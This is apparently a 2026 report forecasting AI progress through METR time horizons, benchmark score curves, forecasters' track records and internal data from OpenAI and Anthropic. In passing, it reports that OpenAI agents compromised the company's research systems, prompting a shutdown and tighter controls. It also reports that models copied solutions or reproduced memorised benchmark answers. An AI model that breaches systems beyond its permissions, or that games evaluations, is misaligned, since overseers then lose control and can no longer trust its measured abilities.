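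The human times may also be wrong, with some known biases making them too long and others too short. METR thinks its times are probably too long for professionals, because the testers lacked the background knowledge that people have in their own jobs. But its bonuses reward the fastest tester, which shortens the times. The usual method also ignores failed attempts, so a task that most people failed can look as easy as one that everyone finished. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failures raises the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. At a doubling time of 131 days, that is only about seven to ten weeks of progress.

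The November 2026 suite includes much longer tasks, but Faisal reports that most of their human times are estimates. The work-week figure is therefore less certain than the five-hour figure from a year earlier, but even a large error would move the dates by only a few months. If a work week is really 20 hours on METR's earlier scale, for instance, the trend is one doubling behind where it seems to be.

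### What the reanalyses found

Errors in the human times affect the doubling time much less than the horizons. If every task really takes people twice as long as METR recorded, every model's horizon doubles and the slope of the line stays the same. This is why the doubling time changed by less than 10% in all of ErnestScribbler's variants. Over five doublings, a 10% error shifts the forecast date by half a doubling time, or about two months at the 131-day rate. Including the uncertainty in the human times widened the horizons' intervals by only 14%.

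The check could not rule out an error that grows with task length. For example, METR may have assigned stronger testers to harder tasks. Those testers would have finished sooner than typical professionals, making the recorded times for long tasks too short. The true growth in horizons would then be faster than METR's estimate.

Fithian and Nguyen examined a different assumption in METR's method, that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for AI. They estimated each task's difficulty from which AI models solved it, then fitted a flexible curve of difficulty against human time. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of time, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose at all. Statistical models built on this curve predicted results on unseen tasks better than METR's approach on all 12 of their measures. Most of the improvement came from predictions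 for AI models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes.

OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-4o (2024) are in or near that range, so their horizons are an unreliable starting point for a trend that begins in 2023. Growth since early 2025 has been above that range. Fithian and Nguyen do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. When they plotted the models' estimated abilities without converting them to minutes, the rescaled points almost matched METR's chart.

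Their result therefore supports the steady trend on the chart but casts doubt on its values in minutes. The older suite has no tasks longer than about 30 hours, so a forecast of when the horizon will reach a work month depends on an untested part of the scale, where difficulty may not keep rising at the same rate. If difficulty hardly rises between 30 hours and a work month, a small gain in ability would extend the horizon most of the way to a month. If it rises steeply, the horizon could seem to stall even while models kept improving as fast as before.

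The horizons also fit several different growth curves. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four reasonable curves to data from the enlarged suite, and they matched the past about equally well but gave very different forecasts. METR prefers an exponential because it fitted the models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which grows faster than exponentially. METR rejects a logistic curve because it has seen no slowdown and because early data cannot pin down a ceiling, but neither reason rules out a ceiling.

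### From five hours to a work month

A work month is about 167 hours, a twelfth of a 2,000-hour working year. Starting from five hours, the fraction done is 5/167, or 3%, and the number of doublings remaining is

log₂(167/5) = 5.1.

The table starts from Opus 4.5's release on 24 November 2025. The last column gives the horizon that the same rates predict for a year later, when the reported figure was about 40 hours.

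| Doubling time | Work month reached | Horizon expected in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months (METR's rounded figure) | November 2028 | 16 hours |
| 196 days | August 2028 | 18 hours |
| 165 days | March 2028 | 23 hours |
| 131 days | September 2027 | 34 hours |
| 3.6 months | June 2027 | 49 hours |
| 89 days | February 2027 | 83 hours |

The 131-day rate came closest, and METR published it in January 2026, so a forecaster could have used it at the time. The 3.6-month rate did nearly as well, but METR calculated it afterward from data that included the latest models. A straight line through the horizons of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5 would have predicted 11 hours. Over this year, doubling was a much better assumption than linear growth, and the recent doubling time was better than the long-run one.

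Uncertainty about the starting point affects the forecast less than the choice of rate does. At 131 days per doubling, the trend reaches a work month in January 2028 if it starts from the bottom of Opus 4.5's interval, and in April 2027 if it starts from the top. METR noted in March 2025 that even a tenfold error in its measurements would move arrival dates by only about two years. At the recent rates, such an error would move them by 12 to 14 months.

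In November 2026, a horizon of 40 hours was 2.1 doublings short of a work month. Those doublings would end in July 2027 at a doubling time of 3.6 months, in August 2027 at 131 days, and in December 2027 at 196 days. These dates are much closer together than a year earlier, when the same three rates gave dates 14 months apart. With so little growth left, exponential and logistic curves give similar dates, unless the logistic curve's ceiling is close to or below a work month. If METR can build tasks that measure a work-month horizon, it is reasonable to expect one to be reported in the second half of 2027.

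### How dated forecasts have done

Several people have published forecasts that later measurements can test. The comparisons are rough because METR changed its tasks between the forecasts and the results.

| Forecast | Prediction | Later figure | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's seven-month trend, March 2025 | 40 hours in about May 2028 | About 40 hours in November 2026 | 18 months too late |
| AI 2027 scenario, April 2025 | 4 hours at 80% by the end of 2025 | About 1 hour (estimate) | About 2 doublings too high |
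| Fast case described by ryan_greenblatt | 8 hours by August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 1.8 doublings too high |
| Ajeya Cotra, January 2026 | 24 hours at the end of 2026 | About 40 hours in November 2026 | At least 0.7 doublings too low |
| S-curve of Ge and colleagues, 2026 | Ceiling of about 10 hours at most | About 40 hours in November 2026 | At least 2 doublings too low |

The date in the first row comes from applying METR's trend to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR itself made a looser projection in 2025, that AI agents would be able to do a wide range of week-long tasks if the trend continued for another two to four years. The 40-hour horizon arrived after 20 months, before the two-year mark. But "a wide range" of tasks is a higher standard than a 50% success rate on mostly software problems, so METR's projection has not yet fully come true.

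The 8-hour horizon was an example of what very fast progress might look like by August 2025, not a central forecast. According to ryan_greenblatt, there had been fairly good arguments that companies' large increases in training could bring such progress that year. Actual progress was only somewhat faster than before. The shortfall is smaller on the enlarged suite, at 1.2 doublings, because GPT-5's horizon is longer there. If growth continued steadily after Opus 4.5, the horizon passed 8 hours in about February 2026, half a year later than in the fast case.

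Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, began with the long-run trend, which implied that AI would complete tasks of a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Because growth might have sped up, Cotra raised the median forecast to 24 hours. This adjustment was too small. Extending the 131-day doubling time to the end of the year would have given 42 hours. Cotra conceded the error within about a month, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

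AI 2027, the AI Futures Project's April 2025 scenario, assumed superexponential growth. The 4-hour figure is how one reader interpreted the scenario's chart, in the discussion where tdo reported GPT-5's results. The 80% horizon would have had to grow almost tenfold in under five months to reach 4 hours. The one-hour figure in the table is based on the assumption that the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon was the same for Opus 4.5 as for GPT-5.

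AI 2027's curve still seems to be ahead of the measurements. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared the curve and estimates based on METR's chart with internal data from OpenAI and Google on much messier real work. At 80% reliability, the METR-based estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's, while AI 2027's were 111 and 114 times as high. The AI 2027 curve is therefore about three times as high as the METR-based estimates, or five to six months ahead of them at the recent rate. The METR-based estimates are themselves indirect, because Naam derived them from an index of benchmark scores.

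The scenario did better at forecasting how much AI would speed up AI research. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who wrote AI 2027, calculated this speedup from METR's assessment of Anthropic. Their result matched the level the scenario had forecast for five months later. A forecaster can therefore overestimate the growth in task length while underestimating its consequences.

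*METR Time Horizons*, written after the January update, estimated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with 3.3-fold on the old trend. It forecast that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success) made up a sizable part of computing budgets. A doubling time of 3.6 months is also tenfold growth a year, so growth had not slowed by November 2026, though it could still slow in 2027.

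Forecasts that used the long-run rate, or expected growth to level off, were too low, while those that expected a sudden jump or steadily accelerating growth were too high, at least for 2025. Extrapolating the most recent well-measured doubling time would have worked best over this period, but the same rule failed badly for solar power in 2011, when it relied on a short burst of growth. Twenty months of AI forecasts are not enough to show that it is generally the best rule.

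### What would count as completion

The predicted completion date depends heavily on what counts as completion. The table again starts from a five-hour time horizon in November 2025. Its dates for 80% reliability are based on the gap between GPT-5's 50% and 80% horizons.

| Finish line | Doublings | Date at 131 days | Date at 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work month, 50% success | 5.1 | September 2027 | June 2027 |
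| Work month, 80% success | 7.5 | August 2028 | February 2028 |
| Work year, 50% success | 8.6 | December 2028 | June 2028 |
| Work month, 50% success, in a field where horizons are a hundredth as long | 11.7 | February 2030 | May 2029 |

METR found similar exponential trends in other fields but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several powers of ten, so the last row is not an extreme case.

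Requiring 80% success adds about 10 months if task length doubles every 131 days, and the delay may be longer. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* claims in its title that 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude. If they are ten times too long, that would add another 3.3 doublings, or more than a year. An employer may also need far higher reliability than 80%, especially where nobody checks the result.

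METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs. METR rated them on 16 features that make work messy, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports that the average score was 3.2 and no task scored above 8. Each task has a clear scope, needs little outside information and has an answer that a program can score. METR has found models do worse on messier tasks, and worse still when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic tests. METR compares its task times to those of a new hire or a freelancer, so a task that counts as a month might take an experienced employee much less time.

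A month-long task, in METR's sense, is also hard to split up. Solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems counts as doing a one-hour task a thousand times. METR's example of a long task is debugging a complicated system in which each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. Few people spend a month on a single task of this kind, so a model with a horizon of a few hours could take over much of a month's ordinary work. Even a model with a one-month horizon could fail at the parts of that work that depend on judgment or on knowing the workplace.

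## Benchmark scores: does a score of a few percent mean the test will soon be solved?

Four AI benchmarks began with best scores of 8% or less. Models have since nearly solved one, FrontierMath. On a revised version of another, SWE-bench, they reached 80.9% before OpenAI stopped using it. The best scores on the other two are about 55% and 21%. On all four, doubling the early percentages would have predicted faster progress than occurred.

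### Why scores follow an S-curve

Each new model attempts the whole benchmark and solves whatever is within its ability, whereas sequencing laboratories had to work through the genome piece by piece, with most pieces taking about the same effort. If most of a benchmark's tasks are moderately difficult, a steadily improving series of models first solves only the few easiest tasks, then many tasks in a short time, and finally the few hardest.

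Let A be a model's ability, D the difficulty of the middle task and s the spread of the difficulties. A simple formula for the score p has the same form as METR's curve for task length:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = (A − D)/s.

The left side is the log-odds of the score, the natural logarithm of the share solved divided by the share not solved. It is −3.9 at 2%, zero at 50% and 2.2 at 90%. If ability rises by the same amount every year, the log-odds rise in a straight line, even though the percentage does not. A forecaster can convert past scores to log-odds, extend the line and convert the result back to a percentage.

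Suppose the best score rises from 2% to 4% in a year. If the percentage keeps doubling every year, the score will go from 2% to 90% in log₂(90/2), or about 5.5, years. If the log-odds instead keep rising by 0.714 a year, as they did in the first year, covering the 6.09 between 2% and 90% will take about 8.5 years.

| Years from the first score | Doubling the percentage | Straight line in log-odds |
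|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% |
| 1 | 4% | 4% |
| 2 | 8% | 7.8% |
| 3 | 16% | 14.8% |
| 4 | 32% | 26.2% |
| 5 | 64% | 42.0% |
| 6 | over 100% | 59.6% |
| 7 | – | 75.1% |
| 8 | – | 86.0% |

The log-odds projection is a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, so it never gives a date for a perfect score. Going from 90% to 99% would take another 3.4 years.

How long models take to go from 2% to 90% also depends on how much the tasks vary in difficulty. A small gain in ability is enough if the tasks are about equally hard, but a much larger gain is needed if their difficulty varies widely, and which case applies can't be determined from a single score of 2%.

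A low first score is also not very precise. On the Remote Labor Index, a test made of freelance projects, the best score was initially 2.5%, or six projects out of 240. Six successes are consistent with the system being able to do anywhere from about 1% to 5% of similar projects, a range of more than two doublings.

Some test makers also choose tasks that models fail. For Humanity's Last Exam, the organizers tried every question on leading models and rejected any that a model answered correctly (University of Sydney, 2026). This guaranteed low first scores. It also means part of the early rise may not reflect real improvement, since the models probably missed some of the remaining questions by bad luck and a similar model might get them right.

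### Four tests and three projections

SWE-bench asks models to fix reported problems in 12 open-source Python projects and checks the fixes with hidden tests. In the October 2023 paper that introduced it, the best model, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96%. In August 2024 OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems chosen from 1,699 that software engineers had screened for faults, and GPT-4o scored 33.2% on it. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026.

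Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 experts in many academic fields. At its release in early 2025, GPT-4o scored 2.7% and OpenAI's o1 scored 8%. A forecaster who took GPT-4o's score as the fraction done would have counted 1.6 doublings too many, because o1 already scored higher. There's AI For That's *Humanity's Last Exam*, which lists developers' own figures, reports 44.4% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026. It lists the same score for xAI's Grok 4 Heavy seven months earlier, but that system used software tools, so the two scores are not comparable. Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam* reports 55.5% for Claude Fable 5, a mid-2026 model.

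FrontierMath consists of original mathematics problems that typically take a specialist several hours, and sometimes days. Models solved under 2% in November 2024. The best score had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026, according to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

For the Remote Labor Index, human reviewers judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least equal to a professional's. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports that the median project is 11.5 hours of work for $200, and that Manus, the best system at the October 2025 launch, scored 2.5%. Later models reached 4.2%, 8.3% and, by mid-2026, 15.8%. In October 2026, Scale Labs listed Claude Opus 5.5 first with 21.25%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 20.83%.

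The next table sets the pace from each test's first score and one later score, then projects the best score at a third date.

| Test | Scores used | Date projected | Doubling | Log-odds | Equal gain in points | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 1.96% (October 2023), 33.2% (August 2024) | February 2026 | over 100% | 99% | 89% | 80.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 8% (early 2025), 44.4% (February 2026) | Mid-2026 | 75% | 61% | 56% | 55.5% |
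| FrontierMath | 2% (November 2024), 40% (end of 2025) | September 2026 | over 100% | 85% | 64% | 94% |
| Remote Labor Index | 2.5% (October 2025), 15.8% (mid-2026) | October 2026 | 40% | 34% | 23% | 21.25% |

The log-odds line was more accurate than doubling on three of the tests, but a straight line in percentage points was more accurate still, partly because the middle of an S-curve is nearly straight. On FrontierMath, however, the straight line fell 30 points short. Extrapolating by doubling gave April 2026 as the date for reaching 90%, and the log-odds line gave November. The actual score passed 90% between June and September.

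These comparisons are rough because three of the four tests changed along the way. When a test becomes easier partway through, the early pace looks too fast. SWE-bench Verified left out many impossible problems, and models got more help on the Remote Labor Index. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports budgets of $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, compared with $30 at the launch. It also reports that results improved with the addition of a second AI agent, which criticizes the work until it approves it or the budget runs out. Some of the rise to 15.8% therefore came from the new setup.

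Of the four benchmarks, only the Remote Labor Index still has a low best score, so its next scores will be informative. The table uses its average pace over the year to October 2026.

| Method | 50% reached | 90% reached |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling | March 2027 | June 2027 |
| Log-odds | May 2027 | April 2028 |
| Equal gain in points | May 2028 | Mid-2030 |

At the slower pace since mid-2026, even the log-odds line would not reach 90% until about 2030.

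The S-curve formula assumes that a single ability determines which tasks a model can do, which is doubtful here. The Center for AI Safety found that models were no less successful on projects that take people longer, so the method behind time horizons does not work on this test. Models took minutes to finish some digital art and coding projects that would take a person hours, but they failed at transcribing music, which a professional can do quickly. If the remaining projects need skills that are improving slowly, the score could level off for a while.

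The score also depends on who grades the work. An automated judge, adjusted to agree with people on earlier models, gave GPT-5.5 17.9%, while human reviewers gave it 6.25%, a difference of 1.5 doublings. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make a picture of a finished bathroom, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was crude. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this.

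### Why 100% is a poor finish line

OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified after auditing 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems, mostly tests that checked for details missing from the description, such as a particular function name.

Those faults affect about 82 problems, or 16.4% of the test. A model that had never seen the answers could therefore hardly score above 83.6%, and the best score was already 80.9%. Measured against 100%, scores rose by 1.8 in log-odds in the year to August 2025 but by only 0.35 in the next six months. Measured against the 83.6% ceiling, they rose by 2.6 in the year and 1.2 in the six months, so progress hardly slowed. Faulty problems could account for the whole apparent slowdown. But the calculation is fragile, because an error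 of a percentage point or two in the ceiling would change the 1.2 figure a great deal.

Models can also exceed such a ceiling if their training data included the answers. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original fix or exact wording for some problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. For one of them, it recalled a setting from the project's release notes that the hidden tests required but the problem description omitted.

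OpenAI recommended another test, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The company then estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. If that estimate is right, at least 10 of the 80.3 points came from broken tasks, which is possible because some tasks accept incomplete fixes. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. Scale Labs has since published a second version, on which Claude Opus 5 scores 99.4%.

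FrontierMath had even more errors. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* explains that a June 2026 update corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the set. Before the update, GPT-5.4 Pro had scored 50% on the main set and 38% on Tier 4, a small set of especially hard problems, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Fable 5 scored 87% on the corrected main set and 88% on the corrected Tier 4. The corrections probably account for some of that jump, but GPT-5.5 reached only about 75% on the corrected Tier 4, so the newer Fable 5 was clearly better too.

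Training on the answers is a less likely explanation for the FrontierMath scores. OpenAI funded the benchmark and has access to many of the problems, while Epoch AI withholds others. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 10 of the 20 withheld Tier 4 problems and 5 of the 28 that OpenAI could see.

A forecaster could also have gone wrong by inferring a ceiling from the limits of current models. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reports that GPT-5 solved none of ten unsolved problems, even with a hundred extra attempts at each. The estimated limit of 70% applied to the models of that time, and newer ones soon passed it.

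When models master a test, researchers write a harder one and scores start again near zero. GPT-6 Astra reached 98% on Tier 4, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) then tested five models on 68 unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Astra solved two, or 3%, and the other four models solved none.

This new score also depends on the rules. Each model gets one attempt per problem, with $300 and 72 hours. By 29 October, people and AI systems had together solved 17 of the 68 problems, or 25%, many of them in a single release of proofs by OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Those solutions count toward a model's score only if they came from an official run. Later models may learn a published proof in training, so a fair comparison has to leave that problem out. The remaining problems will tend to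 be harder, and nobody knows whether all of them can be solved.

### How well people have forecast scores

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, organized a contest in which professional forecasters predicted scores on MATH, a set of competition math problems. The best model at the time solved 6.9%. The forecasters' combined prediction for June 2022 was 12.7%, a little less than one doubling, but the best score by then was 50.3%. They had not expected a score that high until 2025.

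Statistical forecasts have been more accurate for average scores across many tasks than for scores on individual tasks. In *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024), David Owen of Epoch AI predicted the scores of larger models from those of smaller ones. When the larger models used ten times as much computing power, the predictions were off by an average of 6 percentage points for the average score on a group of hard tasks and 18 points for individual tasks. Owen already knew how much computing power the larger models used. Forecasting when a score will be reached is more uncertain because it also requires guessing when someone will train such a model.

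In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale and colleagues (2025) tested six forecasting methods with hindcasts on 38 models. They then used one that predicts a model's general rating from its release date, and its benchmark score from that rating. They forecast that the best systems would reach 87% on SWE-bench Verified by early 2026, which was 6 points too high and slightly above the ceiling implied by the benchmark's faulty problems. They had warned that their forecasts might be too low because these left out the gains from letting models reason for longer.

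More recent human forecasts have again been too low. In August 2025 Todd joined a forecasting panel and predicted scores on FrontierMath of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. Models passed 32% a year early and had nearly reached 97% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, Todd predicted 23% for the end of 2026, well above the average of the experts and professional forecasters, but the score had reached 53% by the end of 2025.

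Todd attributes these errors partly to treating a rise from 2% to 4% as equivalent to a rise from 10% to 12%, when it is more like a rise from 10% to 20%. Comparing scores by their ratio works only when they are low. In log-odds, a rise from 2% to 4% is equivalent to a rise from 10% to 18.5%, from 50% to 67%, or from 90% to 95%. Todd also says it was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and many of the forecasts therefore assumed a rate between the old and new ones.

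### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Owen's finding that averages are easier to predict than single tasks is a good reason to combine benchmarks. Epoch AI's index combines more than three dozen of them and requires at least four scores for each model, according to Epoch AI's *Impact report 2025*. The index uses much the same formula as the S-curve above. Epoch AI assigns each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, choosing the values that best reproduce the known scores. Because many models have taken several of the same tests, the index can compare an old model with a new one even if they have no test in common. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

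The result rises more steadily than scores on most individual benchmarks. Epoch AI found that the best score has risen linearly, by 14 points a year, since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview. o1-mini scored 137, so two years at that rate gives about 165. GPT-6 Astra, which Adamczewski and Bloom were testing by September 2026, scored 166. The comparison shows no sign of a slowdown, though it is not an independent test if the line was fitted partly to recent models.

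The steady rate doesn't hold for models without this kind of reasoning. They gained only 6 points a year, so a forecast that extended their slower trend would have been far too low. Like a time horizon, the index has no maximum, so a forecaster has to choose a score that counts as completion and work out what a model with that score could do.

A model's overall index score can also mask large differences between fields. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra 170 points in mathematics and 164 in software, while Claude Fable 5.1 has 167 in software. Astra's six-point gap equals about five months of progress. For a test in a single field, past scores on that test and the models' scores in that field are likely to be better guides than the overall index.

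### Tests that stay near zero

All four histories are of tests that became famous, so they are a biased sample. Developers like to announce results on tests where their models have improved, and they have little to announce about a test on which every model scores 1% for years. To learn how often a low score leads to a high one, a researcher would have to list every benchmark that began below, say, 5%, including abandoned ones, and follow each for the same number of years.

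Some benchmarks stay in use despite years of low scores, and those scores can then rise suddenly. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles published in 2019, general-purpose language models went from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to only 5% with GPT-4o in 2024. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%. Extending the earlier trend by any of the three methods would not have predicted this jump, because o3, unlike the earlier models, could reason at length before answering.

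Some current tests may be at that early stage. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) introduced EBR-bench, which uses a complex board game to test whether AI improves with experience, and concluded that models struggle to do so. Forecasters have little basis for predicting when such a test will be solved until scores on it have begun to rise.

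## Evidence from inside AI companies: real work and what drives the trend

AI does much worse at real research inside AI companies than on tests. OpenAI's figures for October 2026 imply that its agents have a 50% time horizon of a little over two hours in the company's own research, while the best models reach about 40 hours on METR's tests. The companies' internal data also bear on what drives the trend, and evidence is growing that AI itself is now one of the drivers.

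### Task length in OpenAI's own research

OpenAI's researchers hand tasks to coding agents, AI models that write and run programs over many steps. The September edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how the company scores this work. An AI classifier judges whether the agents succeeded, and OpenAI leaves out tasks whose outcome is uncertain. It groups the tasks by the estimated time a person would have needed.

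The success rates below come from the November edition of *Research acceleration*, as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The horizons come from fitting METR's curve to the two success rates, assuming typical task lengths of 2.8 and 5.7 hours in the two bands, and are not OpenAI's own figures.

| Measure | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
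| Completed without help, 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Completed without help, 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The implied 50% horizon doubled about every five months, a little more slowly than horizons on METR's tests. It would have to double 6.2 more times to reach a work month of 167 hours, which at that pace would take until May 2029. The trend on METR's tests reaches 167 hours in the second half of 2027. The 80% horizon hardly changed, but that estimate is much less certain because it extends the curve to tasks far shorter than those in either band.

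Part of the gap between tests and work comes from how OpenAI measures success. METR gives a model complete instructions, whereas a researcher may leave out details and correct the agent along the way. In the months before September, over half of the successful 4–8 hour tasks involved at least one intervention. Researchers also gave agents longer and higher-level tasks over the year, so the success rates may understate how much the agents improved. But researchers probably don't assign some tasks they expect an agent to fail, which would make the agents look better than they are.

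The agents' success varies widely with the type of work. EconoTimes reports that they succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the software that runs finished models for users. High-level planning was still a tiny part of the agents' output in August.

OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A system could meet this definition and still complete only 35% of much shorter tasks unaided, because the definition allows for human direction and sets no minimum success rate. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

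### Naam's comparison with METR's trend

Google has started to publish similar data. Naam derived METR-based estimates for the same models from their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. These estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal 80% horizon and 41 times Google's. For the most capable models on 1 September, the same method gave 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's.

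These ratios imply internal 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure is close to the 16 minutes in the table above, so the published success rates support it.

The larger ratios are less convincing. If the gap between 50% and 80% horizons is the same as for GPT-5, METR's 40-hour horizon corresponds to about 7 hours at 80%. That is about 36 times OpenAI's 12 minutes, so the 33-fold ratio looks about right and the 26.7-hour estimate may be several times too high.

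Naam lists three objections: the index may be a poor measure, Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies, and some real tasks may be impossible.

A fault in the index is unlikely to explain the whole gap. A 33-fold difference is about five doublings, and at recent rates the index rises by about five points each time the time horizon doubles. To explain the whole gap, a model's score would have to be about 25 points too high, but GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra differ by only 16 points.

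A lead by Anthropic cannot explain the 33-fold and 41-fold ratios either, because each ratio compares the same models on tests and at work. But Anthropic's models may be better at real work. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic said that Claude succeeded at 76% of the company's hardest and least specified coding tasks in May 2026, 50 percentage points more than six months earlier. That figure is hard to compare with OpenAI's 35% and 46% without knowing how long the tasks would take a person and how much help Claude had. Naam complains that Anthropic has not released data as detailed as OpenAI's.

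Impossible tasks could explain much more. A researcher may ask an agent to find a bug that isn't there, or to reach a result that the data don't support. If 15% of real tasks are impossible, a model has to succeed at 94% of the possible ones to succeed at 80% of all tasks. On GPT-5's curve, this would cut the 80% horizon from 25 minutes to less than five, but the 50% horizon by only about a third. If 20% of tasks were impossible, only a perfect model could reach 80% at any length.

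The 50% horizon is therefore a safer basis for comparison. METR's 50% horizon of 40 hours is 18 times the one implied by OpenAI's data, and still more than 10 times as long if 15% of the tasks are assumed to be impossible. Part of the remaining gap may come from differences between the models, because METR's figure is for the best model available, while OpenAI's covers whatever models its researchers were using.

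A forecast depends more on whether the gap between horizons at work and on tests is growing than on how large it is. If horizons at work stayed a factor of 18 below those on tests, every finish date would move back by the same 15 to 18 months. Naam found that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend. If that continued, the delay would get longer with every doubling. However, four months is a short period, and the implied 50% horizon grew at nearly METR's rate.

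### Work without a clear right answer

METR's newest tests suggest one reason why models do worse at real work. In November, Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that call for judgment. The models failed to design a useful evaluation and were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America. Developers have made their largest gains in coding and mathematics through reinforcement learning, which works best when a program can check the answer. It is harder to apply when success can't be defined exactly or takes a long time to confirm, as with choosing a research direction.

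Progress on tasks with a clear score has been very fast. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic regularly asks its models to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. The speedup doubled every 2.7 months on average.

In January, METR pointed out that its tasks are all self-contained, while most work that takes people months requires collaboration. A model could therefore reach a one-month horizon on METR's tests without showing that it can coordinate with colleagues. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the newer, more open-ended tests but said that fully understanding these abilities will take much more work.

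### Computing power and money

AI companies have to keep buying more computing power to sustain the trend, and much of the money comes from rising sales. Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In the first months of 2026, it grew at an eightfold annual rate. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so total growth sped up as Anthropic's share of revenue rose.

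Anthropic's growth has since slowed. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026), its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, 12 times as much as a year earlier. Revenue rose 47% from the previous quarter, compared with 144% the quarter before. Growth of 47% a quarter would still multiply revenue 4.7-fold in a year. But Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million, mainly because of expensive short-term computing contracts. It has also committed to spending about $895 billion, or 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, mostly on computing and infrastructure.

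Anthropic's commitments secure a great deal of future computing power, but the company can pay for it only if revenue keeps growing quickly or investors cover the difference. Investors have become less willing to do so. Reuters attributed a sharp fall in AI-related shares in November partly to doubts about financing and the returns on AI spending. A shortage of money would have little effect on when models reach a one-month horizon on METR's tests, which is about two doublings away, but it would have far more effect on when they reach a finish line six or more doublings away, especially if Whitfill, Snodin and Becker are right that horizons grow in proportion to investment in computing.

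By mid-August, the median OpenAI researcher's agents were using more than $600 of computing power a day at the prices customers pay, and a tenth of researchers had agents using more than $7,000. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the top figure had reached $23,000 a day by November. The number of experiments per OpenAI researcher also reached a record in August, but the company's available computing power had grown too, so the record does not show how much the agents contributed.

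Safety restrictions can also interrupt development. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research systems, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training, then restored it with tighter controls. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In August, new security rules for its Astra model cut the computing power that researchers used on models of that class by 59% in a week. Researchers made up about 85% of the decline by using other models, so the rules redirected their work more than they reduced it.

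### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

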